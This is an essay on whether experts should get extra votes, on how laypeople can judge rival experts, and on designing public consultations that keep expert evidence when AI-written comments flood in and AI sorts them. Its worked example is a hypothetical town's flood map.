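Estlund's best-known objection appears in *expert/boss fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He grants that some people know better than others what the law should be, then asks: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, the truth of Catholicism would entitle Catholics to rule everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including people who are mistaken about other things.

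The philosopher Jason Brennan replies that epistocrats can treat ignorance as a reason to withhold power, because bad decisions affect everyone, without claiming that knowledge creates a right to rule. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post on his argument, reports his conclusion that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. Brennan's premise has some force in the town, where people on Mill Lane could fairly complain about a decision based on a map that nobody had checked. But checking the map would resolve that complaint without changing anyone's vote.

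Another objection to giving experts extra votes is that tests of competence favour some social groups. Suppose a town has 4,000 homeowners and 1,000 renters, and gives three votes instead of one to anyone who passes a test on flooding. Half of the owners pass, but only a fifth of the renters do. A spending proposal has the support of 60% of owners, whether or not they passed, and no renters. With one vote each, the proposal would lose with 48% of the vote. The extra votes raise its share to about 51%, so it passes.

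| | One vote each | Three votes for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' votes | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Renters' votes | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Renters' share | 20% | 15% |
| Support for the proposal | 48% | 51% |

The proposal now passes only because the test gave owners more power. People who passed the test were no more likely to support the proposal than others in their group.

The town could scale the renters' votes back up to 20%, and the proposal would fail again. Estlund thinks this kind of correction is not enough, because people who pass might also be more prejudiced, or share some bias that nobody has thought to measure. He argues that it is reasonable to object on those grounds even without proof. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens generalise the worry and argue that selecting voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased group.

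Estlund's standard is demanding enough that, by his own account, it also rules out defending equal votes on the grounds that people who would otherwise have less power have special insight. Equal voting would then need another defence, such as fairness. His objection is much weaker against evidence that others can check. A resident can accept that a doorstep is 40 centimetres below the flood level without accepting that whoever measured it is wiser than she is.

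### Landemore's case for including everyone

Estlund concedes that some people may know better, but the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a group usually knows better than any few of its members. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she says a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and on their *cognitive diversity*, the variety of ways they see and solve problems. Including more people is the simplest way to increase this diversity. Selecting the "best and brightest" tends to reduce it, because people with the same training think alike. When a group is too large to deliberate, she prefers to choose representatives by lottery.

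Her argument relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem solvers beats a group of the best individuals. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example that can be adapted to flood maps. Suppose a map can be in one of four states, from worst to best: A, B, C and D. A surveyor can only turn A into B and C into D, and a drainage engineer can only turn B into C. The surveyor is better on average, but two surveyors who start with map A get stuck at B, while a surveyor and an engineer who take turns reach D.

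The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone ranks the maps in the same order, nobody ever makes a map worse, and each imperfect map has someone who can improve it. Romaniega argues that the benefit to the group comes from somebody's ability to make progress where the others are stuck. He also proves a similar theorem in which ability outweighs diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic, though he doesn't deny that diversity matters.

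The assumption about ranking fails in the town. If every resident could see that the hydrologists' map was better, the hydrologists would not be outvoted. The 4,970 residents also add little diversity on this question because they all rely on the same map. Landemore accepts that majority rule amplifies an error that most voters share. She thinks the worst case is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent, but the town has dissent and a vote count would still override it.

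Her account does include deliberation before the vote. *The Argument for Democracy*, a later chapter, holds that deliberation followed by majority rule ensures that no information or viewpoint is ignored "under the right conditions". The experiments on hidden profiles suggest that those conditions are hard to create. Landemore's argument is therefore a good reason to include the hydrologists and hear them out, but it does little to justify trusting a tally of comments.

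An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that proposals like Landemore's for randomly chosen assemblies treat politics as a search for good answers and leave out power and conflicting interests. For example, people on Mill Lane and people on higher ground may agree about every fact and still want different flood walls because their interests differ.

### How can laypeople judge rival experts?

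Any scheme that gives experts more weight has to identify them. *Authority and Expertise* argues that deferring to an expert is justified only if it doesn't bring back problems very similar to the ones it was meant to solve. For example, residents who can't judge a flood model may also be unable to judge which flood modellers to trust.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree. The town could apply them to the thirty hydrologists and the engineers who drew the map.

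| Evidence | What the town could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Which side answers the other's objections | A polished speaker can seem better informed than she is |
| Agreement from other experts | How many support each side, and how they reached their views | They may all rely on one source |
| Appraisals and credentials | Degrees and professional standing | The people who award them may share the field's mistakes |
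| Interests | Who pays each side and who gains | Both sides may have something to gain |
| Track record | Earlier predictions that people can now check | Severe floods are rare |

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds support only if, given that the first expert believes the claim, the second is more likely to believe it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the first hydrologist's opinion raises the odds that Mill Lane would flood from even to 4 to 1. If a second hydrologist would agree with him 90% of the time when he is right and 45% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds to 8 to 1. If she would agree 90% of the time either way, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

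Track records may be the best of Goldman's five sources of evidence for judging experts, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. His example is a solar eclipse. Most people can't predict one a century ahead, but anyone standing outside on the day can see whether the prediction was right.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these are good signs of expertise but doubts that laypeople can use them when it matters most. A well-prepared debater will seem more expert than a real expert who debates badly. Independence is even harder to judge, because good scientists rely on each other all the time and only specialists can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Levy thinks people mostly use such criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, the town engineers' advice about whom to trust will persuade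 residents who already trust the engineers, but not those who believe the town faked the map.

This is a strong objection to asking 5,000 residents to pick the right expert. It is weaker against a survey of one disputed street, because residents could see the result for themselves.

### Shared bias, interests and lived knowledge

Experts can also all make the same mistake. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Goldman adds that a whole field may overstate its findings to attract funding, or miss evidence because it excludes certain points of view. If every hydrologist in the region relied on the same rainfall records, a reviewer from another region with other data would be more useful than a thirty-first local hydrologist's signature.

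Money can distort expert opinion without anyone lying. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the town, a landowner could hire a hydrologist to argue that Mill Lane is dry, and a builder could hire one to argue for a longer wall. The engineers who drew the map also have reputations to protect. The town should ask everyone who claims expertise to declare who pays them, but it should still check their evidence, because an interest doesn't make a claim false.

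Some people without credentials know important facts. A resident may remember that the water reached the third stair of her house in an old flood. Goldman compares judging experts to judging eyewitnesses, where a listener can ask whether the witness was there and could see what she describes. The town can likewise check whether the resident lived there at the time and whether a photograph or a stain on the wall supports her account. A filter that kept only comments from people with degrees would discard her evidence before anyone could check it.

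Lived knowledge can also concern harm. Coyne draws on *standpoint epistemology*, the view that a person's social position affects what they can know, to argue that often only people in a situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them. Someone who uses a wheelchair may notice that the planned wall blocks the only level route to the shops. Finding such harms requires consulting a wide range of people rather than a proportional sample, which might include no wheelchair users. Estlund would still object to giving wheelchair users extra votes, because he also applies his argument to victims of injustice who claim special insight. But they don't need extra votes to report a blocked route, which others can then check.

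The design of a US system for allocating donor kidneys shows what it takes to combine both kinds of knowledge. In David Robinson's account, as described in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families. Experts could use medical data to predict who would live longer with a new kidney, but not to decide how to balance those extra years against fairness to older patients. After a decade, the group reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

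### Advice without extra votes

The most defensible arrangement lies between epistocracy and a simple count. Experts give evidence, can require officials to respond to it, and have the same vote as everyone else on what to do. Estlund points out that people can improve a discussion without voting on the final decision. He raises this as a problem for democrats, since a wise elite could listen to everyone and then vote alone, but the point applies equally to experts. The hydrologists' survey would be no more informative with 166 votes behind it than with one.

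*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) defends a similar division of labour, in which LLMs would advise an elected assembly whose members would still deliberate and vote. Špecián argues that LLMs are easier to consult than human experts and have no careers to protect, but that training gives them values of their own. He therefore suggests having several LLMs debate and write dissenting opinions. Debate and dissent would help little if the LLMs had all learned from the official map.

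One objection is that advisers have power even without extra votes, because they choose which facts to mention and how to frame the options. Špecián accepts that no useful advice is free of values. An engineer who tells the town that the wall is "safe" has decided how much risk is acceptable. She could instead say how likely the wall is to fail and let the residents decide whether to accept that risk.

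Another objection is that officials can reply to the hydrologists and still ignore them. Giving the hydrologists extra votes would prevent that, but it would also bind the town when they were wrong. A duty to reply at least leaves a public record that a court, a journalist or a later council can use.

The restriction on votes need not apply to estimates. If the town asks a panel how likely Mill Lane is to flood, it can give more weight to members who have done well on performance tests. An AI developer can do the same with annotators who judge factual accuracy. In both cases the weights affect what the decision-makers believe, but the decision-makers still choose what to do.

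### When the experts disagree

Advice is harder to use when experts contradict each other. In June 2003, a Brisbane newspaper alleged that the city council had suppressed a 1999 study by engineers and hydrologists. According to the newspaper, the study found that the next major flood would be one to two metres higher than the town plan allowed for. The Crime and Misconduct Commission's *Brisbane River Flood Levels* (2004) confirmed that the council had not released a series of flood reports from 1998 to 2000. The Commission found poor record-keeping but no official misconduct.

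That verdict did not settle whether the study was right or whether the council should have published it. The commission could act on a decision to withhold information only if there was evidence of an improper motive, such as corruption. The council had sent a draft to a flood trust in neighbouring Ipswich, with a note saying it had not endorsed the report and the public should not see it yet. The council's caution about an unsettled estimate is understandable, but outside experts can't demand a reply to a report they have never seen. The council could have published the study with its reasons for doubting it.

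The public also needed to know what the official flood line meant. After severe floods, an inquiry heard in 2011 that people had thought buildings above the "Q-100" line were safe, according to SBS's *Floods inquiry to hear more evidence*. Many believed that a significant flood would come only once in a hundred years, but the chance was 1% every year, or 26% over 30 years of at least one such flood. The fact of where the line runs doesn't settle whether a 26% risk is acceptable, which is a question of value. The inquiry's final report in 2012 recommended a new study of the river, according to the Queensland Government's *BRCFS Technical Summary Report*.

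Suppose the town's hydrologists put the chance that the map is wrong about Mill Lane at 80%, while its engineers put it at 20%. Giving qualified people extra votes would not help, because both sides are qualified. The town should first ask which measurement would most change either side's estimate, and pay for it if it is cheap enough.

If the disagreement remains, the town can still work out how it affects the decision. Suppose protecting Mill Lane would cost £1 million and prevent £10 million of damage if the map is wrong and a one-in-a-hundred-year flood comes within 30 years. On average, the protection would save £2.1 million by the hydrologists' estimate and £0.5 million by the engineers'. It would pay for itself on average if the chance that the map is wrong were above about 38%.

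That threshold does not scientifically establish what the town should do. Residents might build the protection even if they believed the engineers, because they care more about avoiding a disaster than about saving money on average. They might also refuse it at 50% because the money would do more good in a school. An AI summary that reported only the average of the two estimates, or only the larger group's view, would hide the disagreement residents need to know about to make that choice.

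## A consultation process that keeps expert knowledge

Experts who advise without extra votes depend on officials to read and respond to their evidence. Some institutions already require this. These institutions judge a comment by its content, so a point can matter as much when one person raises it as when ten thousand do.

### Duties to consider and reply

A US federal agency that proposes a rule must usually invite comments and respond to the significant ones when it publishes the final version, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. Courts have generally treated a comment as significant if it would, if correct, require the agency to change the rule. The agency can reject such a comment, but it has to explain why.

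In 2024, the US Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an air-pollution plan while a legal challenge continued, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had left a technical question unanswered. The EPA had written a single plan for 23 states whose emissions worsen ozone levels in neighbouring states. According to ELR's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the agency chose the controls that would improve ozone levels most cost-effectively, assuming that all 23 states would take part. The challengers asked whether the same controls would still make sense with fewer states. The EPA pointed to a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states if others dropped out. Nossaman's *Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement for Agencies to Respond to Public Comments*, a law firm's summary, reports that the majority thought this clause did not address the concern.

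Another law firm's summary, Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, concludes that an inadequate reply to a factual challenge can bring down a whole rule. But the dissenters disputed that any commenter had raised the question. According to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, they argued that the court itself was the first to state it, and that the majority had not found the plan unreasonable in substance. A hydrologist who relies on this kind of duty should therefore name the streets and explain the error, because a court might decide that a general complaint about the map needed no answer.

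English courts require public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously before making a decision, though officials don't have to answer every response. The standard comes from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed it in 2014. In 2018, the High Court ruled that the Mayor of London's policing office had acted unlawfully in deciding to close Wimbledon police station, because it had not properly considered one resident's response. If the flood town were in England and its officials had read only an AI summary that left out Mill Lane, they might struggle to show that they had considered the hydrologists' evidence.

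The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reviewers' comments together with its authors' replies. Its 2021 report on climate science drew about 78,000 comments, and review editors check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment. This process failed for the IPCC's 2007 report, which wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although reviewers had questioned the passage. A 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, found that the authors had not dealt with those comments adequately. A written reply therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the point, but the record did let outsiders see where the process had gone wrong.

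When an expert group can't agree, some members may publish a *minority report* with their own conclusions and reasons. The physicist Richard Feynman did something similar in 1986, when he added a personal appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He recorded that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If Feynman had written only that estimates varied, readers wouldn't have known that it was mostly the engineers who were worried. However, only panel members can write a minority report, and the town's hydrologists aren't on the panel.

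### Comments that cost almost nothing to write

Duties to read and reply to comments are easier to meet when comments take effort to write. Mass campaigns made these duties harder to meet long before LLMs. In 2017, US regulators received over 20 million comments on internet rules, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Many were form letters, which software can group. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, points out that near-duplicates are harder to identify when AI words the same point differently for each sender. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* had predicted this problem.

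Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources linked AI to a surge in demand on a public body. The cases include consultations in the UK, Germany and Japan. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, and their number rose in 60%. The strain has been moderate so far, and the researchers don't claim to know how much of it AI caused, since some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

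When the important fact is in one paragraph, a long submission makes it easier to miss. A group of local government lawyers says most complaints to UK councils are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest known one runs to about 200 pages. These figures come from a Guardian report relayed in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email after staff raised concerns about long AI-written texts. In TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), an official warns that some appeals are so lengthy "you are at risk of missing something".

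Deleting suspicious comments can also delete expert knowledge. The UK health department excluded 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping because it judged that bots had generated them (Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*). If the town used a filter that wrongly rejects 5% of human comments, and its mistakes were independent, it would delete one or two of the thirty hydrologists' comments. But if the hydrologists had all used the same AI assistant to tidy their prose, the filter might delete all thirty.

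Asking people whether they wrote a comment can be slow and inconclusive. An air-quality agency in southern California contacted about 175 people whose emails looked suspicious. Only five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine.

AI also weakens some of the signals that officials use to recognise a serious comment. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that a polished style and a well-organised argument no longer show that the sender put in effort or knows the subject.

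Official guidance mostly deals with repeated comments and the labelling of computer-generated ones. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations in 2021, before most people had access to AI writing tools. According to GAO, the Conference advised agencies to consider posting one example of a set of identical comments, or reporting how many they received, and to flag computer-generated comments. The US tax authority has no policy on identical or computer-generated comments and says it can't identify those written with AI. GAO recommended that it adopt a policy, but the Treasury disagreed, saying its existing guidelines were deliberately flexible. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every agency a year to adopt one.

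Other measures are quicker but less precise. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had blocked some internet addresses, dismissed consultation comments in batches and considered charging fees. Fees put off poorer people most, and a dismissed batch could include an expert's comment.

Agencies also use AI to sort comments, but the categories may not suit expert evidence. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. In the town, a hydrologist who wants the flood wall but reports an error in the map would count as a supporter, and that category would not record the error.

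### The flood consultation, step by step

The table shows one way the town could combine AI sorting with the older duties to check and reply. Some of the steps are established practice, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | What the AI does | What a person decides | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate facts from preferences | Splits comments into factual claims and wishes | How to word the form, and whether a sample of the splits is right | Proposal |
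| 2. Merge duplicates | Groups matching claims and links each to every original comment | Whether the claims really match | Agencies use software to find near-identical text; merging reworded claims needs more testing |
| 3. Record the support | Notes the place, the alleged error, the evidence and any credentials | Whether the record matches the original | Proposal |
| 4. Flag claims that could change the decision | Estimates what would follow if each claim were true | Where to set the cutoff | Partly tested, in the UK transport department's search for rare points |
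| 5. Check the flagged claims | Finds relevant documents | Independent specialists judge each claim | Expert review is long established |
| 6. Publish the claim, finding and reply | Drafts replies | An official corrects and signs them | The IPCC and US agencies publish replies; AI drafting is a proposal |
| 7. Report preferences separately | Summarises what people want | Councillors decide how to act on it | Surveys and AI summaries are both in use |

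The town can separate much of the factual information from preferences on the form, by asking first whether anything in the plan is wrong and how the person knows, and then what she wants. Some people will still mix the two. For example, "I would never buy a house on Mill Lane" could be a matter of taste or a warning about flooding. If the meaning is unclear, the AI should put the sentence in both the list of facts and the list of preferences, because an extra entry takes only a few seconds to read.

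If the AI merges the hydrologists' claim with the claim that the town faked the map, it produces the same vague theme, "doubts about the map", that a poor summary would. The links to the original comments let a person separate the claims again. If the AI fails to recognise reworded copies of a claim, one campaign could fill the list. The record should show how many people made each claim, but that number shouldn't affect whether the town checks it. The town would then need to do only one check for ten thousand AI-written copies, provided the AI recognised them as copies.

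**Recording the support.** A useful record might include a claim that Mill Lane would flood although the map shows it as dry, a measurement putting a doorstep there 40 centimetres below the printed flood level, and a note that two separate surveys support this. An LLM could drop the measurement or invent a survey, so the record should quote key facts word for word. Credentials should be optional, because eyewitnesses may have none. The form should also have a field for who paid for any evidence. Some people GAO interviewed worried that well-resourced groups dominate US comment processes and that some commenters write mainly to prepare for lawsuits.

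**Flagging.** A claim is worth checking if

chance that it is true × benefit of knowing > cost of checking

In the earlier example, protecting Mill Lane would save an average of £1.6 million if the map were wrong (a 26% chance of preventing £10 million of damage, minus the £1 million cost). A conclusive survey costing £2,000 would therefore be worthwhile if the hydrologists had more than a 1 in 800 chance of being right. This means the town should check some claims it thinks are probably false. The faked-map claim may be worth checking too, since a specialist could compare the map with the original survey data. The main danger is that the AI misses the importance of a technical claim, such as one about friction in the river channel. It should read the original comments as well as the merged records, although it may make the same mistake on all thirty comments.

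The specialists who check the claims shouldn't be the engineers who drew the map or the hydrologists who objected to it. The town should ask them what data they used, and shouldn't tell them how many people made each claim. If they disagree, they should publish a minority report instead of a compromise figure. They could also answer the kind of prediction questions that can reveal a correct minority.

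The glacier error shows that a reply to a concern should state what somebody checked. "We have noted your concern" would not be enough. The town should publish its replies before it makes a final decision, so that people can challenge them.

Commenters can also help catch mistakes earlier. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) recommends showing participants how the AI categorised their input and letting them flag misrepresentations. Few people may do this, since only about 9% of HABERMOLT's users had ever revised what their agent wrote. But if each of the thirty hydrologists independently had a 9% chance of correcting a mistake, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them did, compared with 9% for a lone expert.

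**Reporting preferences.** Comments are a poor measure of public opinion because commenters choose to take part and AI can inflate the number of comments. A survey of randomly chosen residents would be better. If the specialists find that the map is wrong, the town should correct it before running the survey, so that residents aren't asked about a plan that no longer exists.

### How many claims must specialists read?

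Suppose the 5,000 comments contain N = 400 different factual claims, and a share u = 5% of them, or 20, are correct and important enough to change the plan. (These figures are invented.) The AI flags a share h of these sound claims and, by mistake, a share f of all the others. The number of claims it sends to the specialists is

F = N × (h × u + f × (1 − u))

If the specialists have time to read only C of them, and C is smaller than F, they will have to choose. If they choose at random and always recognise a sound claim when they read one, the number they find is

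h × u × N × C / F

| AI setting | Sound claims flagged (h) | False alarms (f) | Claims sent to specialists | Sound claims missed, time for 60 | Sound claims missed, time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 20% | 94 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Medium | 75% | 10% | 53 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| No AI | | | 400 | 17 | 15 |

The best setting depends on how much time the specialists have. If they have time to review 60 claims, the loose setting does worse than the medium one because they leave a third of the claims it flags unreviewed. If they have time for 100, the loose setting is clearly the best. The town should therefore decide how many claims the specialists will review before it chooses a setting.

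More review time may be good value. At the loose setting, the specialists read 41 more claims than at the medium one and find three more sound ones. At 15 minutes a claim and £100 an hour, each extra sound claim costs about £340. Surveys would add to that cost, but the error on Mill Lane alone is worth £1.6 million.

A campaign could overwhelm this process by using AI to submit false claims. If it submitted 1,000 different ones, the loose setting would flag 294 claims, and specialists with time to check 100 would miss about 14 of the 20 sound ones instead of two. With the medium setting, they would miss about ten. The town could ask everyone to name a place and a way to check the claim, but an AI could invent those as well. Reading the most consequential claims first would probably help more than choosing at random, although a campaign could exaggerate the consequences too.

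### Planting comments to test the process

The town doesn't know h, because it can't count the sound claims it never noticed. Airports face a similar problem with weapons in luggage, so their X-ray software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into a scan to test whether the screener notices. The town could plant expert comments in the same way.

Weinberg argues that an AI tool should be ruled out unless independent tests show that it protects dissenting and rare contributions about as well as human summarisers do. One way to test this would be an audit with planted comments, which would adapt the earlier experiment with an invented town to a real consultation and its staff.

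An independent auditor would wait until the consultation closed and then work on a copy of the plan and the comments, so that her changes couldn't affect the real decision. She would introduce errors into the copied plan, such as a wrong ground level for a street, and add invented comments in which hydrologists explain the errors. She would also add unfounded claims as decoys. Some errors would appear in one comment and others in five or thirty, and the wording would range from plain to highly technical. Staff would process everything as usual, without knowing which comments she had planted.

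Suppose she plants 60 sound claims and follows them through the process.

| Stage | Planted claims remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 60 |
| On the list of factual claims | 57 |
| Still separate after merging | 51 |
| Recorded with the right place and evidence | 48 |
| Flagged by the AI | 36 |
| Confirmed by specialists | 34 |

Overall, 57% of the claims survive, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The process loses twelve claims at the flagging step, more than at any other, so the town should try to fix that step first. The share of decoys that the AI flags estimates the false-alarm rate for unsupported claims.

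The result also helps estimate what the real consultation missed. If the process finds 57% of genuine claims and the specialists confirmed 12, there were probably about 21, and the town missed about nine. This works only if the planted comments resemble real ones. Hydrologists who know they are writing for a test may explain themselves unusually well, which would make the process look better than it is.

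Even if all 60 planted claims survived, the true rate of loss could be as high as 5%. The town should set a minimum score as well as requiring the AI to match human readers, which is Weinberg's standard. If people preserved 30% of the planted claims and the AI preserved 35%, the AI would meet that standard while losing almost two thirds of them. The auditor should also write new comments for every test, because a supplier that had seen the old ones could tune its software to find them.
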